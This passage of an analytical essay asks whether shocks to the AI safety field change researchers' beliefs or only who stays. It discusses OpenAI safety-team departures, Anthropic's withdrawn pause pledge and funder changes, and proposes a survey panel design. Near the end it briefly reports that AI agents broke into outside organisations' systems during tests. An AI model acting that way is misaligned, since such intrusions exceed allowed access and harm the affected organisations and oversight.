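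In 2026, Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* announced that Demski and his former colleagues Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat were joining Gillen and Kaarel Hänni at Resolution to carry on in the spirit of the MIRI team. Salary records might show Demski leaving the field in 2024 and returning in 2026, but he kept doing the work throughout. Gillen considers efforts to delay or stop the race to superintelligence generally more important than technical research, a view close to MIRI's own.

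These researchers could be compared with other theorists whose funding didn't depend on MIRI, but both groups are too small to estimate an effect. The new strategy may have mattered more to students choosing between technical and policy work. One commenter on the announcement predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would only dissuade people from technical research. If training programmes' application forms from before 2024 recorded who had influenced the applicants, the programmes could check whether those who named MIRI moved towards policy more than those who named someone else.

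### OpenAI: the leaders left first

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to solve the alignment problem for highly advanced AI within four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI then disbanded the team. According to MIRI's summary, Leike left because the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed and because he thought safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

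So the event partly consisted of departures. A study that treated the end of the team as the shock and counted only later departures would miss the two most prominent ones. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Staffers Responsible for Safety Are Jumping Ship* described those two as the latest in a series, so others had left even earlier.

The best figure for the wider losses comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in April 2024 and spoke to Fortune (2024) that August. He estimated that about 16 remained of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety there. He described the departures as uncoordinated, with people "sort of individually giving up". Losing almost half of a group in months is striking, but his estimate doesn't include the group's normal turnover for comparison, and he was a critic of OpenAI.

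Junior members of the Superalignment team did not choose their leaders' resignations, so the end of the team was closer to a shock for them. Researchers could compare them with safety staff in OpenAI's other teams. But everyone at the company experienced its turn towards products, so the comparison could not measure any effect of that turn. The groups would also be tiny. If each had 15 people, and nine people left one group and five left the other, the exit rates would differ by 27 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 34 points.

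The pattern recurred that October, when Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI as the company disbanded his AGI Readiness team. He had advised OpenAI on how ready it and the world were for AGI. The Obsolete Newsletter treated his resignation and the team's disbanding as further signs that OpenAI was moving away from its original mission. Brundage planned to stay in the field and keep working on AI policy.

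### Anthropic withdraws a pledge

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause developing and deploying its models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of dangerous capability. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0, which dropped that pledge (Anthropic, 2026).

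Explaining the change, an Anthropic executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In a statement to Business Insider that Firstpost quoted, the company also cited a lack of effective regulation. Neither reason implies that Anthropic's leaders had become less worried about AI. They could have raised their estimates of the risk and still concluded that pausing alone would not reduce it. Critics may doubt this explanation because the change also suited the company commercially, but whether or not the explanation is sincere, an organisation's policy is a poor measure of its leaders' beliefs.

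Many members of the field had reason to care about the pledge but no say in it. Some may have taken jobs at Anthropic because of it, and others may have cited it when arguing that companies could regulate themselves. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered such commitments by any company worthless. A person who had counted on the pledge could reasonably raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe, even though AI systems were no more capable than the day before.

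Staff who joined Anthropic before it published the pledge in September 2023 could serve as a comparison group, because the pledge can't have attracted them, whereas it may have attracted some later recruits. If the withdrawal drove people out, the exit rate should have risen more among the later recruits. However, earlier staff probably hold more valuable shares and more senior jobs, so they might be less likely to leave whatever the company did. Safety staff at other AI companies are an alternative, but there are few of them. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* puts safety teams at less than 5% of staff in each of the five large companies it covers.

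The time available for a clean comparison was also short. Further versions of the policy took effect on 2 April, 29 April and 26 May, the first 37 days after version 3.0. That summer, security incidents and pauses in training at AI companies gave people new reasons to stay or leave. A resignation from Anthropic in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about the pledge unless the person explained why they left.

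### When a funder changes its criteria

A funder can change a field's average belief by changing what it pays for, because new criteria select among grant holders by the kind of work they do, which often correlates with what they believe. The loss of FTX's money, by contrast, affected grant holders regardless of their views on AI.

Suppose a funder supports 100 researchers. Twenty of them work on an unorthodox line of theory and put the risk of catastrophe at 60% on average, while the other 80 do mainstream work and put it at 20%. The average across all 100 is 28%. The funder then stops funding the theory, and half of the 20 leave the field. The average among the remaining 90 is 24.4%, although nobody has changed their mind and the funder may have had no opinion about the risk.

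A small shock of this kind may have occurred in 2024, when Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation Good Ventures, withdrew from several small areas. In its post about the decision, Open Philanthropy put the cuts at less than 5% of annual grantmaking and apologised to the affected grantees for the "negative surprise". Good Ventures also declined to support research on whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration.

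In reply to critics, Moskovitz said that every area he funded used up some of his energy, and that this was harder to justify where he lacked conviction. He gave public disputes and the stress of political work as examples of non-financial burdens. These reasons have little to do with how dangerous AI is, which makes the decision more useful as a shock than MIRI's. Grantees also had no part in the decision and apparently didn't expect it. Researchers could compare them with people doing similar work for other funders, if they could find enough such people. Open Philanthropy called the dependence on one funder a structural risk, especially in work on global catastrophes.

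Good Ventures also partly reversed its decision. On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures would again consider research on the moral status of AI, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, and a few smaller areas. If the original cuts pushed people out, some should have returned after that date, and new people should have entered. The effect might be modest, because Open Philanthropy was by then working with more donors and didn't consider the reversal a large change.

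The harshest critic was Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, an organisation that had lost some of its funding from Open Philanthropy. In a separate online discussion, he claimed he could think of nobody who had created or shaped the AI safety field and could still get Open Philanthropy to fund the work they thought most important. His examples included Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Demski and Garrabrant. He was largely guessing how the funder would treat applications, and he conceded one or two likely exceptions. Another researcher called the claim obviously false, because many of the field's early figures had moved to AI companies or governments and no longer needed grants.

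That reply rebuts the claim about who shaped the field, but it doesn't rule out selection. If researchers with conventional views can find salaried jobs while those with unusual views depend on grants, stricter criteria will mainly remove the latter.

Later events count against the claim for Demski and Garrabrant. Both now work at Resolution, which received a $160M grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy (*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*). The grant supports a large organisation with many other projects, so it doesn't prove that the funder would have paid for their research alone, but it does show that they weren't permanently shut out of its money.

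A funder's criteria can also change what people say while they stay in the field. Habryka said that Moskovitz's decisions had had a chilling effect. Moskovitz accepted this, and said he had not intended the effect and would try to reduce it. A grantee who stops mentioning an unpopular view will look in print like someone who has given it up. An anonymous survey would be more likely to show that she still holds it.

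### What a resignation reveals

A resignation makes news when a well-known person leaves and blames the company's attitude to safety. People who leave quietly, or who cite family or a better offer, are much harder to count, and some of them may have had the same complaint.

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had presented departing employees with an agreement that barred them indefinitely from criticising the company, or even admitting that the agreement existed. They risked losing equity they had already earned. As MIRI recounts, executives then told former employees that they would not enforce these terms. Silence before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that a former employee was content, and a rise in public criticism afterwards could come from people feeling free to speak.

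Suppose 14 people leave a company in each of two years, six of them over safety. In the first year, an agreement keeps four of the six from saying publicly why they left, and two speak out. In the second year, without the agreement, five speak out. Newspapers would report that safety resignations had more than doubled, although the same number of people left for the same reasons in both years.

Public explanations for leaving also tend to concern the company more than the technology. Leike complained about computing power and priorities. This suggests he no longer expected to make AI safe at OpenAI, which is useful evidence about the company, especially since he had seen its decisions from the inside. But he could have concluded this without changing his estimate of how dangerous advanced AI is, and colleagues who stayed may have been just as worried but more hopeful about their influence.

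Departures can also change a company's average belief without changing the field's. Suppose that 14 of 30 safety staff put the risk at 50% and the other 16 put it at 20%, for an average of 34%. When the 14 resign, the average inside the company falls to 20%. If they all take safety jobs elsewhere, as some of the people who left OpenAI around 2020 did when they founded Anthropic, the field's average doesn't change. A survey of the company alone would show that its safety staff were much less worried about AI than before, even though the more worried staff had only changed employers.

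## What would have to be in place before the next shock?

It is too late to ask FTX's grant holders how dangerous they thought AI was in October 2022, because people's memories are unreliable, as the satisfaction surveys showed. Researchers need a study already running when the next shock comes if they are to separate updating from selection. They would have to design it without knowing whether the shock will affect the field's funding, reputation or evidence about AI.

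### A list of members and a random schedule

The study would start with a list of members, drawn up by a written rule. For example, researchers could list everyone who, on 1 January, works on reducing AI risk at one of 60 named organisations, holds a grant for such work from one of ten named funders, or has published on the subject in the past year. Applying the rule again each January would show who had stayed, left or joined. The researchers should record which parts of the rule each person meets, so that they can count departures under each definition of membership. The list would also let them identify who didn't answer a survey, which they couldn't do if they recruited people through an open link on a forum.

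Each participant would get a five-minute questionnaire every 13 weeks, on a randomly assigned schedule. With 400 participants, about 31 would be due each week. When a shock came, the people due in the four weeks before it would differ only by chance from those due in the four weeks after. Some people due just before the shock would reply late, after hearing the news. Researchers should still group participants by the week they were due, even though this would slightly understate the effect.

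Each participant would also have answered 13 weeks earlier. If estimates of AI risk have since risen by 1 point among people due to answer before the shock, and by 5 points among people due to answer after it, the estimated effect of the shock is 4 points.

The questions have to stay the same, even if someone thinks of better wording. Three would cover the chance of catastrophe, the date of human-level AI and the priority AI risk deserves, and a fourth, about nuclear war, would serve as a placebo. Participants would also say whether they still work on AI risk and how likely they are to keep answering the questionnaire. Kolenikov examined whether panelists' own ratings of this kind predict who drops out. Answering every quarter may affect people's beliefs, so researchers could hold back 100 randomly chosen members and question them for the first time after a shock.

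A shock can change people's jobs and funding, so researchers have to record beforehand how exposed each person is. They would ask who employs each person, what share of their income comes from each funder, how long that money will last, how many years they have worked in the field and how much they use the newest AI models. These records soon go out of date. The survey company SSRS, in *Panels They Are a-Changin'*, notes that a panel can look stable overall while its individual members change a great deal, and it updates its panelists' details every year. Some grants in AI safety last only a summer, so researchers should use the quarterly questionnaire to ask whether any of these details have changed.

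### Keeping people in the study after they leave the field

NIMLAS's *Attrition Research Review* (2026) links dropout to how often questionnaires are sent, the burden on participants, earlier missed responses and a weak bond with the study. But asking less often isn't necessarily better. *Intervals, Incentives, and Individual Habits*, a preprint on online studies, found that shorter gaps between sessions improved retention, while the rate of pay had no significant effect. Its participants were people who answer questionnaires for money on crowdsourcing platforms, and busy researchers may behave differently. Short questionnaires every three months seem a reasonable compromise.

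A new panel also loses people for reasons unconnected with any shock. *The Lifecycle of a Probability Panelist*, from the research organisation NORC, describes a "honeymoon" of six to nine months, after which participation slowly declines. If researchers launched a panel in January and a funder failed in August, this decline could look like people quitting the field. Recruiting part of the panel every few months would help, because participants would then be at different stages when a shock happened.

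Leavers should get the same questions and the same pay as everyone else. A leaver's work email address will stop working, and she may feel no connection to a study of a field she has quit. Researchers should therefore ask for a private address when she enrolls, and present the study as one about AI, not about the AI safety community. They should also store names separately from answers and promise that no funder or employer will see individual replies. Otherwise a grant holder with doubts would have good reason to hide them. If nearly all leavers answered, researchers would not need Lee's bounds.

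### Which events count?

Researchers who pick events after looking at the answers are likely to find effects that don't exist. If they tested ten events a year for effects on three beliefs, at the usual 5% level, they would expect one or two significant results a year even if no event had changed anyone's mind. They should publish an analysis plan beforehand, with one main question and criteria for which events qualify. To qualify, an event might need a clear public date and evidence that most members didn't expect it. It might also have to threaten the main income of at least a tenth of members or reach a set level of severity.

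For incidents involving AI, researchers could borrow an existing method for rating severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes how two expert reviewers independently classified 10 incidents, including by how serious the harm was, and then settled their disagreements. Two reviewers who had seen none of the survey answers could rate a new event this way within a week. They would also have to rate how surprising it was, because a near miss that hurts nobody could change more minds in the field than a fraud that costs millions.

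The researchers should then report every qualifying event, including those with no apparent effect. That would avoid the gap Frese found in earlier studies, where many non-significant results seemed to be missing.

### How many people would it take?

For one group asked twice, the smallest average change that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

smallest detectable change = 2.8 × s / √n

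Here n is the number of people who answer both times, and s is the standard deviation of their individual changes. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the usual significance threshold in standard errors, and 0.84, the extra margin needed to pass that threshold four times out of five. For a comparison between two groups of n people each, the result is √2 times larger.

If estimates of p(doom) have a standard deviation of 25 points and a person's two answers correlate at 0.8, as in the earlier example, the changes in people's answers have a standard deviation of about 16 points. The table uses 15.

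| People in each group | One group asked twice | Two groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 6.0 points | 8.5 points |
| 100 | 4.2 points | 5.9 points |
| 200 | 3.0 points | 4.2 points |
| 400 | 2.1 points | 3.0 points |

Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many people. The 49 researchers whom Zhang and colleagues matched would have been enough to detect a 6-point change, but detecting the 2-point rise among stayers in the invented field would require more than 400.

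The group that a shock hits may be much smaller than the panel. If 40 of 400 participants held grants from a funder that failed, the smallest difference the study could detect between them and the other 360 would be about 7 points. Adding a thousand more people without such grants would only reduce that to 6.7. Recruiting as many people as possible from each major funder and employer would be more useful, since nobody knows which of them will be in trouble next.

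The random schedule gives quick but imprecise results. With about 123 people due in the four weeks on either side of a shock, the study could detect an effect of 5.4 points. After 13 weeks everyone would have answered again, and the study could detect an average change of 2.1 points, but by then other news might have caused some of that change.

Detecting an effect on departures also requires large groups. If 15% of unexposed members leave in a year, the smallest difference in exit rates that a comparison of two groups of 100 can detect is about 17 percentage points. With two groups of 200, it is about 11.

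To test for evaporative cooling, researchers would compare what leavers and stayers believed before the shock. If 40 of the 400 members left, the study could detect a gap of about 12 points between the two groups' earlier estimates. If the leavers' estimates were 12 points lower, their departure would raise the field's average by only 1.2 points, because they make up a tenth of the members. The study would probably miss a smaller effect from departures.

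In a small field, researchers might be able to survey nearly everyone. If the field had 500 members, 400 of them answered twice and the other 100 were similar, researchers could detect a change of about 1 point in the field's average, because so few people would be missing. Attributing that change to a shock would be no easier, because some members would have changed their minds anyway, and this ordinary variation still limits any comparison between exposed and unexposed members.

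### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The closest existing study is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. About once a month, it surveys computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy specialists, as well as members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The researchers found experts through citation counts, conference papers, employers and similar records (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). At least one of the first three surveys was completed by 339 experts.

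LEAP pays experts $2,000 for a full year of 12 surveys, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and the second, but by only 4% between the second and the third. Of the experts and superforecasters who completed the first survey, 264 were still taking part by the eighth, in April and May 2026. At most 399 people completed the first, so at least 66% returned about nine months later. The EA Survey kept a much smaller share of its respondents between 2022 and 2024.

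At LEAP's rates, 400 participants would cost $800,000 a year. Five-minute questionnaires four times a year, at $20 each, would cost $32,000.

The eighth survey repeated a question from the first about how much AI will affect society by 2040. Panelists assigned probabilities to levels on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among matched experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among matched superforecasters.

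While 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. If the changes roughly follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.9. The panel had 60 superforecasters, so at least 204 of the matched people were experts. By the formula above, a sample of that size is enough to detect a change of about 0.18, slightly less than the experts' actual rise of 0.20. But a larger expected impact doesn't necessarily mean more worry about AI, because the impact could be good.

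The survey was also open on 8 May, when METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, published a new result. It found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could do software tasks that take human experts about three hours, with an 80% success rate. The best figure when the survey opened was an hour and a half. Comparing forecasts from before and after 8 May could show how quickly panelists reacted. But the survey closed on 11 May, so everyone who forecast after the result was a late respondent. Surveying panelists on randomly assigned dates would have avoided this problem.

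LEAP can show whether its panelists update their beliefs, but it can't measure entry to or exit from the AI safety field. Its organisers choose whom to invite, so a new panelist may have worked on AI for decades. Panelists can also leave the field and keep answering the surveys, or the reverse. People who enter the field after a shock will appear only if LEAP recruits them.

Part of the panel overlaps with the AI safety field. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people they invited. They counted anyone whose work focuses on AI safety, and also anyone whose employer had received funding connected with effective altruism. If 28% of all 339 experts had such ties, that would be about 95 people, enough to detect an average change of about 4 points in p(doom). Results for this group would have to be calculated from individual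 answers, because the published averages reduce its weight to 12%, which is sensible for describing AI experts in general.

### Applying the design to 2026

From July 2026, AI companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI announced pauses in some of its training in August and again in September. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from AI company employees, also appeared that year.

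The incidents come closest to a shock, because they provided evidence about AI and most of the field had no part in them. But people inside the companies may have known before the public did, so researchers would need to record when each participant first heard. The disclosures also came close together. If two were two weeks apart, researchers could use only the two weeks before the first and the two weeks after it. With about 62 people due in each of those periods, they could detect an effect of 7 or 8 points.

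A pause is harder to interpret because it could alarm people who think a company would stop only if it had found something serious, and reassure people who had doubted it would ever stop. Large changes in opposite directions might then average to zero, so the analysis plan should also cover how many people raised their estimates and how many lowered them. The letter, like a change of strategy, could be a shock only for members who hadn't helped write it and didn't know it was coming.

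LEAP recorded experts' views on AI risk shortly before the incidents became public. Its ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June, asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The tenth survey also closed before the disclosures, on 7 July, but it was about AI's benefits, according to *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

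A survey that repeated the questions from the ninth would show whether the same people had become more worried, but it should also ask how likely they think each speed of progress is. As a simplified example, a panelist might consider only slow and rapid progress, agree with the median risk for each (2% and 10%), and give rapid progress a 25% chance. Her overall estimate of the risk is then 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4%. If an incident convinces her that rapid progress has a 50% chance, her overall estimate rises to 6%, although her answers to the original questions haven't changed.

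Even then, a repeat in the autumn would measure the combined effects of everything that had happened since early June. On 12 June, for example, two days after the ninth survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. Researchers might try to isolate the incidents' effects by comparing staff of the companies responsible with staff of other AI companies, but LEAP has too few of either. People at leading AI labs made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents, or about 27 of 339. With so few people split into two groups, researchers could detect only differences of about 16 points or more.

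The next shock could also bring money into the field. If AI company employees sold shares and gave much of the proceeds to safety work, the effect would be roughly the reverse of FTX's collapse. New jobs and grants would attract newcomers and keep some people who had planned to leave. The field's average estimate of AI risk could fall if the new salaries attracted people who were less worried, or rise if the donors favoured people who shared their fears.

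Such gifts would be harder to study than a bankruptcy, because members might hear about them months ahead and delay leaving in the hope of a grant. Researchers could use the quarterly questionnaire to ask people whether they expected new funding and what they would do without it. But most potential entrants would not be on the January list. Researchers could learn what these people believed before the money reached them only if funders put the study's questions on their application forms and let researchers follow the rejected applicants too.
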